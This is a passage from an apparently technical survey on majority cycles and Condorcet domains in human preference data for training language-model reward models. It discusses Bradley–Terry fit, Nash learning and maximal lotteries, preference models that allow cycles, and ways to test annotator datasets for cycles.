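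A majority cycle makes all three terms positive or all three negative, so its cycle sum is never zero. The converse fails, because transitive majorities can also have a non-zero cycle sum:

| a over b | b over c | c over a | Majority relation | Cycle sum | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 67% | cycle | 2.08 | 0.057 |
| 51% | 51% | 51% | cycle | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| 67% | 67% | 20% | abc | 0 | 0 |
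| 67% | 67% | 40% | abc | 0.98 | 0.012 |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | abc | infinite | 0.11 |

The last row shows the group of five annotators from the previous section. Their majority ranking is transitive, yet the Bradley–Terry model fits them about half as well as it fits the two-thirds cycle. A developer therefore cannot use excess loss to determine whether the majorities form a cycle.

### What the representation hides

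A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and then calculates a score from that list. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split the excess loss into two parts. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and q the model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs of responses with the same two representations. Then

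$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

where D(p‖q) is the excess loss from predicting q when the true share is p, and 𝔼 is an average over prompts and pairs. The first term, the *embedding loss*, comes from blurring together responses that annotators distinguish. The second, the *agreement cost*, comes from preferences that the scores do not fit even after the blurring. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs with the same representations, so only the average of p over those pairs matters to the second term.

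Suppose the representation does not distinguish a from c in the two-thirds cycle. Two thirds of annotators prefer a to b and one third prefer c to b, which averages to one half, so equal scores fit the average perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats for each comparison of two different responses. If the representation instead separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle is exposed and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats.

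Dong and colleagues prove that the agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of a weighted average of the squared cycle sums, which gives less weight to triples that include a lopsided pair. The proof uses the fact that score gaps around a cycle add up to zero, so the errors on the three pairs must add up to the cycle sum. For the two-thirds cycle, the bound is a little under a third of the true agreement cost.

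A finer representation can remove cycles as well as expose them. Suppose all annotators agree on a ranking of nine responses, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), but the representation only separates the groups {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. The first group beats the second in five of nine comparisons, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine. The coarse representation therefore produces a cycle even though the annotators agree on the whole ranking. Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the frequency of cycles cannot fall as the representation gets finer, and they note that the frequency itself might fall.

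Their experiments group items by representation and fit one score to each group. The synthetic data come from several types of annotator whose preferences combine a shared ranking, a cyclic component and noise. The real data are Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of conversations with language models), with representations from two pretrained sentence encoders. On all four datasets, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the number of dimensions grows, and their total is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

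The theory does not easily explain the low point in the middle. If a finer representation keeps all the information in the coarser one, the old scores can still be used, so the lowest achievable excess loss cannot rise. In the two-thirds cycle, for example, the loss moves from one term to the other while the total stays at 0.057. A rise in the measured total must have another cause, such as a fitting procedure that stops before reaching the best scores.

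The experiments also don't show that larger reward models do worse. They use small, frozen encoders, whereas developers usually fine-tune an entire language model, and such a model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same representation. Of the datasets, only MT-Bench contains responses to prompts. In another synthetic test, Dong and colleagues alternated between refitting the reward and shifting the data towards high-scoring responses, and the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. This suggests that repeated training won't find a good balance by itself, at least in that setup.

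### Mixing responses: Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A developer could prevent cycles by keeping only annotators whose rankings fit a Condorcet domain, but this would discard the opinions of everyone else. Several methods keep all the annotators and change what training produces:

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Predicted preference shares for any two responses | A language model that may mix several responses |
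| Cyclic preference model | Pairwise comparisons | A preference share for each pair, without one score per response |
| Training by criterion | A separate comparison for each criterion | A language model that does well on its weakest criterion |
| Calibrated set of reward models | The split of votes on each pair | Several rankings, each with a weight |

Nash learning treats training as a game in which two players each pick a response, and a player's score is the share of annotators who prefer that player's response. The solution is a probability distribution over responses that no opponent can beat on average. Voting theorists call this a *maximal lottery*, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning, in its basic form, returns one. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it, even when there is a cycle among the other responses, as can happen with rankings that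 are single-peaked on a tree.

When there is no winner, the lottery mixes. Suppose the shares of annotators with the rankings abc, bca and cab are α₁, α₂ and α₃, all below one half. Pásztor and colleagues give the solution:

$$\pi(a) = 1 - 2\alpha_3, \qquad \pi(b) = 1 - 2\alpha_1, \qquad \pi(c) = 1 - 2\alpha_2$$

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* argues that giving each of the three responses a probability of one third is fair, since picking one would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large groups. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment with a cycle of colours, a model trained by a method of this kind named each colour about a third of the time.

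With unequal shares the result is less intuitive. If 40% of annotators hold abc, 35% bca and 25% cab, the lottery picks response a 50% of the time, b 20% and c 30%, although more annotators rank b first than c. Small changes in the population can also have large effects. With shares of 49%, 26% and 25%, a has a probability of 50%, but if 2% of annotators switch to abc, a becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity when lotteries rank language models for users who speak different languages, even when no majority preference reverses.

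Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They tested this only on a profile with a majority winner, where adding a third colour changed nothing. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a counterexample to the stronger claim that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be picked. If two of three voters prefer a to b, the lottery between them never picks b, but adding a response c that completes a cycle raises the probability of b to a third.

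With language models, Nash learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, so it doesn't return the exact lottery. *Context-dependent agent evaluation* warns that such penalties may change which formal properties hold. If no annotator compared a with c, the model that predicts the preference shares has to extrapolate, much as a reward model does.

Recent experiments favour Nash learning, with some reservations. Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with both Nash learning and reward learning on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Responses from Nash learning won 61% of comparisons, but these were judged by the preference model that had guided training rather than by people. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that standard iterative versions can become exponentially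 less efficient as the penalty weakens, because they explore too few responses. Their version, which deliberately explores more, outperformed reward-based and Nash baselines on several benchmarks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Pásztor and colleagues propose a variant in which a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer and tries to improve on it. In a symmetric cycle the follower always moves to the response that beats the last one, so three attempts cover all three responses. A user with a firm favourite is therefore certain to see it within three attempts, while three independent draws from the lottery would include it 70% of the time. In the HelpSteer2 test the follower's answers beat those from Nash learning 59% of the time, but this requires generating a second response. In a larger experiment, the follower's answers satisfied checkable instructions less often than the leader's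 did (62% against 72%).

### Preference models with room for cycles

Nash learning needs a model of preferences that can itself represent a cycle. The *general preference model* does this by giving each response a direction instead of a score. In its simplest form, responses are points on a circle at angles θ, and the log-odds that annotators prefer x to y are

$$k \sin(\theta_y - \theta_x)$$

Placing a, b and c 120 degrees apart with k = 0.8 reproduces the two-thirds cycle exactly, so the excess loss is zero.

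On the circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and no half-circle contains all three members of a cycle. The model therefore cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three, such as a good answer among three mediocre ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that representing such a response requires more than two dimensions, and that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member. They propose adding an ordinary score to the cyclic part. In the decomposition behind their model, the score is the average log-odds of a response against all others, so it need not follow the majority ranking even when one exists.

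On synthetic data with a cycle and a clear winner, this hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the general preference model. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well a model picks good responses, the differences are small:

| Average accuracy | Bradley–Terry | General preference model (best version) | Hybrid (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

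Most questions in this benchmark have a correct or clearly better answer, so being able to represent cycles has little chance to help. The extra flexibility did no harm there, but the results are weak evidence that cycles matter in practice.

Without a single score, a developer can't just maximise a reward and needs a method such as Nash learning. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that a language model can still exploit errors in general preference models, even though they are richer than a single score.

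### One comparison per criterion

Some cycles arise because people, or the language models that increasingly replace them as judges, combine several criteria. Suppose the ranking of three responses, from best to worst, is abc on accuracy, bca on clarity and cab on brevity. A judge who picks whichever response wins on more criteria will prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Asking about each criterion separately removes this source of cycles. It may also reveal structure in annotators' rankings, which could be single-peaked when they judge length alone.

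In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a language model as judge and a checklist of criteria for each prompt. On 100 prompts, judging each item separately produced fewer cycles than one judgement on the whole checklist, but did not eliminate them. The result concerns the model's inconsistency and may not carry over to disagreement among people.

Their training method therefore allows cycles within each criterion. It trains a language model to do as well as possible against a rival when an adversary chooses both the rival and the criterion, with a penalty that keeps the rival close to the original model. This avoids weighting the criteria, but the criterion on which the model does worst then dominates training, even if annotators care little about it.

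Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the method and with a version that uses one overall judgement. The separate criteria gave a higher score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts (49.2 against 44.2), but a slightly lower one on AlpacaEval after a correction for length (37.6 against 38.2). Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval evidently does not depend on separating the criteria, since both versions did much better than the original model (25.3).

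### A set of reward models

Maximal lotteries protect minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators rank a first, the lottery always returns a, and the other 49% have no influence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues aim to preserve such splits in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They train several reward models and weight them so that the total weight of the models that rank x above y matches the share of annotators who do. For the two-thirds cycle, three equally weighted models with the rankings abc, bca and cab achieve this exactly. Each model's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the three are combined.

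The method needs several votes on each pair but not the voters' identities. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is NP-hard, but the number needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one model at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

They tested this on MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR, with models based on Llama-3-8B. The votes in PersonalLLM come from reward models, and those in the other three datasets come from human annotators. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single ranking could achieve. The single ranking here is a hypothetical model that picks the majority's choice on every pair and is treated as predicting 100% agreement. A single ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities, so it can represent a 60% split. The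 experiment therefore does not show that the set predicts votes better than standard training would.

A calibrated set of models also doesn't determine which model should answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, choosing the model that fits a user's stated preferences, or picking a model at random according to the weights. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested topics.

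Matching the vote shares on every pair does not guarantee matching people's favourites. The earlier mixes of abc with cba and of acb with bca produce the same pairwise vote shares, but half the annotators like c best in the first mix and nobody does in the second.

### The case for one ranking

A single ranking has advantages that these methods give up. Pásztor and colleagues object to the randomness of Nash learning where consistency and reliability are critical. Two patients who ask the same medical question should not get different advice because of a random draw. A ranking is also easier to inspect, because anyone can check which of two responses scores higher, and these comparisons never form a cycle. The same scores can filter training data or select the best of many drafts, whereas pairwise shares need a further rule to do either.

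This argument is strongest when the majority relation is transitive, because annotators can then verify the justification for the ranking pair by pair. In a cycle, any method that always returns the same response has to break the cycle somewhere, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey of social choice and alignment. If where it breaks depends on which pair is missing from the data, the ranking is easy to read, but its order reflects only which comparisons happened to be collected.

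A developer who still wants a ranking can choose which majority to overrule and publish that choice with the scores. How defensible this is depends on the margins. If the three majorities in a cycle are 70%, 65% and 52%, a ranking can respect the first two and overrule only the 52% majority. In the two-thirds cycle, every ranking overrules two thirds of the annotators on at least one pair.

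## Testing real preference data for cycles and for domain structure

Counting votes is enough to test whether the majority relation in a set of annotations contains a cycle. A second test is whether the annotators' rankings form a Condorcet domain, meaning that no mix of those rankings could produce a cycle. Complete rankings of the same responses are enough for both tests, but most preference data consist of pairwise choices or first choices, from which much less can be determined.

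### With complete rankings

Take 100 annotators who hold the six orders in the proportions of an earlier example:

| abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The majority ranking is abc, so there is no cycle. To test for a Condorcet domain, we list the orders that occur on each triple and look for a never condition. None holds here because all six orders occur.

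According to Elkind and colleagues, the time this test takes grows with the cube of the number of responses and in proportion to the number of annotators. With nine responses and 100 annotators, a program checks 84 triples in each of 100 rankings, which takes a fraction of a second.

If every triple passes, the next step is to count the different orders on each pair and triple to see whether the rankings are ample or copious. A hundred identical rankings satisfy a never condition on every triple simply because the annotators all agree.

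If a triple fails, we can measure how far it is from passing by the smallest number of annotators we would have to remove to make it pass. The nine never conditions cover every way to exclude one clockwise order (abc, bca or cab) and one anticlockwise order, so this number is the count of the rarest clockwise order plus the count of the rarest anticlockwise order. In the example, it is 10 + 15 = 25.

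This number is a useful measure of distance, but actually removing the annotators can change the result. If we remove the 25 who hold cab or cba, c is never first, and the majority ranking of the other 75 is still abc. If we instead remove the 25 who hold cab or acb, b is never last, but b now beats a by 45 votes to 30. A developer should therefore report the share and keep everyone in the vote.

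With more than three responses, the triple that requires the most removals gives a lower bound for the whole set. For four responses, a program can find the exact number by trying all 9⁴ = 6,561 ways of choosing one rule for each of the four triples and counting the annotators who break at least one rule. For larger sets the problem is NP-complete, but Elkind and colleagues list a method that repeatedly finds three annotators whose orders on some triple of responses form a cycle and removes all three, until no such cycle is left. At least one of the three must be removed each time, so the method removes at most three times as many annotators as necessary.

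We can also test rankings for a particular structure, such as being single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds the shared line from the outside in. Only a response at an end of the line can come last, so if annotators put three different responses last, no line fits. In the rankings edbca, edcba and decab, only a and b come last, so they are the two ends. Among the remaining three responses, only c comes last, so it goes next to a or b. The first annotator prefers both e and b to c, so c can't lie between them and must go next to a. The other two responses, d and e, can go in either order, so acdeb and acedb both work.

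When no ordering of the responses along a line fits all the rankings, two or three annotators' rankings are always enough to prove it. Either three annotators each rank a different member of some triple of responses last, or two annotators rank some four responses in ways that no single line can fit. A developer can check those few rankings for mistakes before rejecting the structure.

### How many annotators a missing order requires

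An order that nobody in the sample holds may still be common in the population. If a share q of people hold it, the probability that none of m randomly chosen annotators holds it is (1 − q)^m. For a 95% chance of seeing the order at least once, a developer needs 29 annotators if 10% of people hold it, 59 if 5% do and 299 if 1% do.

Small samples can therefore look structured when they are not. If every annotator picks one of the six orders of a triple at random, the sample still satisfies some never condition with these probabilities:

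| Annotators | Chance of satisfying a never condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

Four annotators are far too few for these tests. Ten would be enough to detect random rankings on most triples, but about 60% of samples that size would miss an order held by 5% of people.

Karpov and colleagues give a rule of thumb for larger sets of responses. If s orders are equally common, a sample will typically contain all of them once the number of annotators is well above s log s, which is about 11 for the six orders of three responses and 76 for the 24 orders of four.

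A rare order matters little if the majorities are large enough. If a developer chooses a never condition before seeing the data and none of 299 annotators breaks it, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the population breaks it. By the tolerance bound given earlier, these exceptions can't overturn majorities above 50.6% among the rest. Choosing the condition after seeing the data weakens this conclusion, because one of the nine possible conditions may hold by luck.

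Dey, Nath and Shakya (2019), in *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling*, ask how many rankings one must sample to test whether a whole population fits a domain such as the single-peaked one. They show that an exact answer can require sampling a fixed fraction of the population, however large it is. For example, suppose almost everyone holds abc or acb, and either one or two people hold cba. Removing the cba rankings makes the population single-peaked, but sampling must cover a fixed fraction of the population to determine whether that takes one removal or two.

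The problem becomes manageable if we only need to distinguish populations that are clearly close to the domain from those that are clearly not. Suppose either at most a share ε of people must be removed or at least a larger share ε′. For single-peaked rankings of n responses and a permitted error probability δ, the required sample grows no faster than

$$\frac{2^n n^2 \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)^2}$$

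The bound does not depend on the size of the population. Halving the gap between the two shares multiplies the bound by four. The factor 2^n comes from the number of single-peaked rankings.

With complete data, it is easy to find the fewest responses whose removal makes the rankings single-peaked, but finding the fewest annotators to remove is NP-complete. With only a sample, responses become the harder case. Dey and colleagues prove that testing whether the rankings are single-peaked apart from a few responses requires a number of rankings proportional to the size of the population.

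### With pairwise votes only

Pairwise shares alone usually can't prove that rankings form a Condorcet domain. Annotators split evenly on every pair if half hold abc and half hold cba, but also if all six orders are equally common. Only the first group's rankings form a Condorcet domain, because they satisfy a never condition, while the six orders together violate all nine.

Pairwise shares can, however, refute a domain. Write p(ab) for the share of annotators who prefer a to b. If b is never last, anyone who prefers a to b must hold abc and therefore also prefers a to c. Likewise, anyone who prefers c to b must hold cba and prefers c to a. If b is never first, anyone who prefers b to a must hold cba, and anyone who prefers b to c must hold abc. If b is never in the middle, everyone who prefers b to a also prefers b to c, and the reverse. This gives the following conditions:

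| Rule | What the shares must satisfy |
|---|---|
| b never last | p(ab) ≤ p(ac) and p(cb) ≤ p(ca) |
| b never first | p(ba) ≤ p(ca) and p(bc) ≤ p(ac) |
| b never middle | p(ba) = p(bc) |

The rules for a and c follow by swapping letters. If the shares meet one of these conditions, some mix of the four permitted orders reproduces them. For example, the mix for "b never last" is p(ab) of abc, p(cb) of cba, p(ac) − p(ab) of bac and p(ca) − p(cb) of bca.

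There is a quicker way to check all nine rules at once. Add the shares in pairs around the circle:

$$p(ab)+p(bc), \qquad p(bc)+p(ca), \qquad p(ca)+p(ab)$$

Since p(ac) = 1 − p(ca), "b never last" requires the third sum to be at most 1 and the second to be at least 1. Each of the six never-last and never-first conditions requires one sum to be at most 1 and another to be at least 1, with a different ordered pair of sums for each condition. A never-middle condition requires one sum to equal 1 exactly. The shares therefore rule out every never condition exactly when all three sums are above 1 or all three are below 1.

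In a sum such as p(ab) + p(bc), an annotator with the ranking abc counts twice, one with cba doesn't count, and everyone else counts once. The sum therefore exceeds 1 by the share of annotators with abc minus the share with cba. The test is therefore whether the rankings left after each ranking is cancelled against its reverse are the three clockwise orders or the three anticlockwise ones.

| a over b | b over c | c over a | Three sums | Majority relation | Condorcet domain |
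|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 35% | 115%, 95%, 90% | abc | possible |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 160%, 120%, 120% | abc | impossible |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 133%, 133%, 133% | cycle | impossible |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100%, 100%, 100% | all tied | possible |

The first row comes from the 100 annotators above, and the test fails to detect that they hold all six orders. The second row could come from a group in which 60% hold abc, 20% bca and 20% cab. The majority ranking is transitive in this profile, but some other proportions of the same three orders would produce a cycle.

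The test is rather weak. If a very large group ranks three responses at random, all six orders certainly occur, but the three sums fall on the same side of 1 only a quarter of the time. The test is weaker still with four or more responses, because each triple can pass on its own even if no single set of rankings satisfies all the rules together.

A specific hypothesis about the structure allows a sharper test. In the earlier example, if every annotator first compares the two jokes, a and b, as a group with the two refusals, c and d, then the shares p(ac), p(ad), p(bc) and p(bd) must all be equal. Someone who suspects that annotators first decide whether a model should comply could test this with pairwise votes alone.

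### Sampling error and mistaken labels

Shares estimated from finite samples have sampling errors. If separate annotators judge each pair, the errors in the second row's shares of 80%, 80% and 40% combine when the shares are added. With ten people per pair, the standard error of each of the two smaller sums is 20 percentage points, as large as the excess we want to detect. With 100 people per pair, it falls to about six points, and the excess is clear.

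When a developer tests many prompts, some cycles will appear by chance. In the earlier example of the Luce model, a developer who tested 1,000 triples with three annotators each would find about 33 cycles, although the population has none. The number of observed cycles is therefore informative only when compared with the number that a transitive population would produce in samples of the same size.

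If each pairwise label has the same probability f of being wrong, a true share p appears as f + (1 − 2f)p, and the excess over 1 of each sum of two shares is multiplied by 1 − 2f. As long as f is below one half, no excess changes sign, so these errors weaken the result without reversing it. The result can reverse if errors are more frequent on some pairs than on others.

Repeated judgements give a rough estimate of f. In the small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice again 68% of the time. If their preferences were fixed and their errors independent, f would be 20%, since both labels would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. At that error rate, the excess would shrink to 60% of its true size, so a two-thirds majority would look like a 60% majority. Detecting a cycle would take nearly three times as many annotators as with perfect labels.

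Complete rankings are more fragile, because one careless annotator can break a never condition. If 5% of 500 annotators rank three responses at random, about four of them will choose each of the six orders, so the strict test will almost always fail. The share of annotators who must be removed to satisfy the condition is much more stable. If the other 95% satisfy it, the random rankings raise that share for the triple from zero to only about 1.7%.

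### What rankings of courses and candidates show

Karpov and colleagues applied their measures to rankings of courses by students at AGH, a university in Kraków, from two consecutive years. They put the number of students at 123 in 2003, with nine courses, and 70 in 2004, with seven. The rankings do not form a Condorcet domain in either year. After dropping the compulsory course mentioned earlier and keeping the five most popular of the others, Karpov and colleagues found these counts:

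| Fewest different orders on | 2003 | 2004 | Most that a Condorcet domain on five allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| two courses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| three courses | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| four courses | 15 | 16 | 8 |
| all five courses | 31 | 32 | 20 |

Each of the ten triples appears in at least five orders in 2003 and in all six in 2004, so no triple satisfies any never condition in either year. A Condorcet domain on five courses has at most 20 rankings, so given the counts in the last row, reaching one would require removing at least 11 students in 2003 and at least 12 in 2004. The true numbers may be much higher, because several students can hold the same excluded ranking. These counts don't determine whether the students' majority preferences form a cycle.

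Other collections look similar. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of real preference data, contains no set of complete rankings that is single-peaked. They also describe a study by Sui and others in which the rankings of 47% to 65% of voters in Irish elections fitted a pair of lines. This is weaker evidence of structure than the same fit to one line would be, because two lines restrict rankings much less.

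Majority cycles, by contrast, seem rare in elections, as the surveys discussed earlier suggest. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies from 1970 to 1998 that also suggest cycles are rare, and Hashemi and Endriss agree. So the strict domain conditions almost always fail, but the majority relation is still usually transitive. Election results therefore support the weaker conditions on proportions far more than they support Condorcet domains as a description of voters.

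There is some evidence that discussion brings people's rankings closer to being single-peaked on a shared line. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after discussing an issue. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on the same line. This share rose after discussion, especially on issues that had received little public attention, although participants generally did not agree more on which option was best. However, in simulations by Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, discussion tended to create cycles when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

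Annotators mostly work alone, so the finding does not directly apply to them. Shared instructions might have a similar effect if they lead annotators to judge responses along the same dimension, but that would make the annotators less representative of people who haven't read the instructions.

### Annotator data for language models

A direct test needs several people who rank the same three or more responses to one prompt. The best-known public datasets each lack part of this:

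| Data | What a person records | People per set of responses |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | a comparison of two responses | 4 |
| PRISM | scores for responses in their own conversation | usually 1 |
| Community Alignment | the best of four responses | at least 10 on 2,582 sets |
| Survey for the Community Alignment paper | the best of four responses | about 5,000 |

Newer reward-model training data are no better for this purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) assembled 40 million pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Language models guided by human labels did most of the curation. In addition, one label per pair does not show how different people would rank a larger set of responses.

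Community Alignment comes closest, with 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries and a large overlap between annotators. But first choices cannot reveal a cycle. Suppose 40% of annotators hold abc, 35% bca and 25% cab. Their majorities form a cycle, with 65% for a over b, 75% for b over c and 60% for c over a. If we know only their first choices and count each as a win over the other two responses, we get a different picture:

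| Pair | True share | Share from first choices |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 65% | 53% |
| b over c | 75% | 58% |
| c over a | 60% | 38% |

The second column gives the transitive ranking abc. Converting first choices into pairs always gives a transitive result, because the response with more first choices wins each pair, which ranks the responses by a single count. A developer who finds no cycles in pairs made this way therefore can't tell whether the annotators' full rankings would produce one.

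Annotators' first choices alone can't show that their full rankings fall outside every Condorcet domain. Each response comes first in at least one ranking in the single-peaked domain, so any pattern of first choices is compatible with that domain.

The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the dataset asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose responses to 20 prompts each from a set of 60. For each prompt, the researchers prepared a balanced response and two that expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. They added a fourth response from a standard language model. The three prepared responses suggest a line with the balanced response in the middle. Rankings of these three would be single-peaked on that line if nobody put the balanced response last. The survey did not ask for last choices, but one more question, asking which of the three was worst,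 would be enough to test this.

No one appears to have tested any of these datasets for Condorcet domains or measured how often the majority preferences of their human annotators form cycles. The experiments by Dong and colleagues on Sushi and MT-Bench are related, but they measure misfit rather than cycles. The rate of majority cycles among people who judge language-model responses is therefore unknown.

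### Cycles among metrics and within one model

Researchers have measured cycles in two neighbouring settings where the "voters" are not people. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat evaluation metrics as voters and language models as candidates. They use results from HELM, which records accuracy and running costs, on the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. In formal logic, for example, three metrics rank three models as follows:

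| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

These rankings have the same pattern as abc, bca and cab, so the majorities form a cycle. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That number counts the subjects in which a search found at least one cycle. It is not the rate at which cycles occur, since 22 models alone allow 1,540 triples per subject. When Gordienko and colleagues tested 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics, the majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The share depends heavily on which metrics are combined. Three versions of accuracy always gave a transitive result, which is unsurprising because they differ only in how strictly they match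 the expected answer. One accuracy metric combined with two efficiency metrics gave a transitive result in 80.84% of cases.

In their results on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, domain conditions were again much stricter than a transitive majority. Only four of the 80 datasets satisfied any of the three conditions they tested (single-peakedness, group-separability and near-unanimity), but 40 had a transitive majority relation, and another 21 had a model that beat every other. Some of the 76 datasets that failed all three conditions might still satisfy Sen's never conditions, which are more general.

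Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure that would also suit annotator data. If the domain conditions fail, the next step is to test the majority relation directly for cycles. If there is a cycle, the analyst looks for a response that beats every other and, if none exists, reports the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Gordienko and colleagues also redrew the exam questions at random to see how stable the results were. On average, the winning model stayed the same in 87.1% of these samples and the whole ranking in 75.6%.

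The second setting is a single language model that answers the same questions repeatedly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings. GPT-OSS 20B showed a cycle in the moral dilemmas, which ask whom a car should hit. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

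They then tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever a usually beats b and b usually beats c, a would beat c at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than noise would explain in nearly all cases, even with the wording and order held fixed. But the rule is much stricter than transitivity. If a beats b 67% of the time, b beats c 67% of the time and a beats c 60% of the time, the rule is broken although the majority ranking is abc, so the result does not show how often cycles occur.

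Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that cycles appear when its answers are added up. This is Condorcet's example with one model in place of the voters. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did. The method found three components in human answers to the same moral dilemmas. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, favors protecting people of high status. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent confirmation of the components and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. The components also depend on the statistical model, because pairwise comparisons alone do not determine them.

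Neither study shows how often majorities of human annotators cycle. Metrics can conflict by design, as accuracy and speed do, and a model's repeated answers reflect its training and how it samples text.

### Annotations without a stable preference

All these tests assume that an annotation expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that many do not. They draw on survey research dating to the 1960s, when Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Such answers are called *non-attitudes* when people have no opinion and reply only because someone asked. Other people construct an opinion on the spot, so the wording of the question can determine their answer.

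To look for this in preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues found cases where one person had rated very similar prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent:

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% |

In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of that request.

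The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person rated the same exchange inconsistently. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions apply only to the 44 cases, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gives anyone a reason to have a preference.

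Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent annotators tend to err towards permissiveness. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves reward models.

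The objection applies less to rankings than to ratings. A person may rate two responses 40 and 60 one day and 70 and 90 another day, yet prefer the same response both times. However, the 68% agreement on repeated comparisons suggests that rankings are not fully stable either.

The effect of non-attitudes on a majority ranking depends on how people answer when they have no opinion. If they answer at random, they pull every vote share towards 50% and make cycles harder to detect, but they don't create cycles in a large population. If they all follow the same cue, the effect is worse and harder to notice. Annotators who always pick the longer response share one consistent ranking, and a large enough group of them makes the majority ranking transitive, but it then orders responses by length. A developer can guard against random answers by repeating a small part of the comparisons, as Ghafouri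 and colleagues suggest, but people who follow such a cue will pass that check. To find them, the developer has to change the cue, for instance by shortening the longer response without altering its content and asking again.
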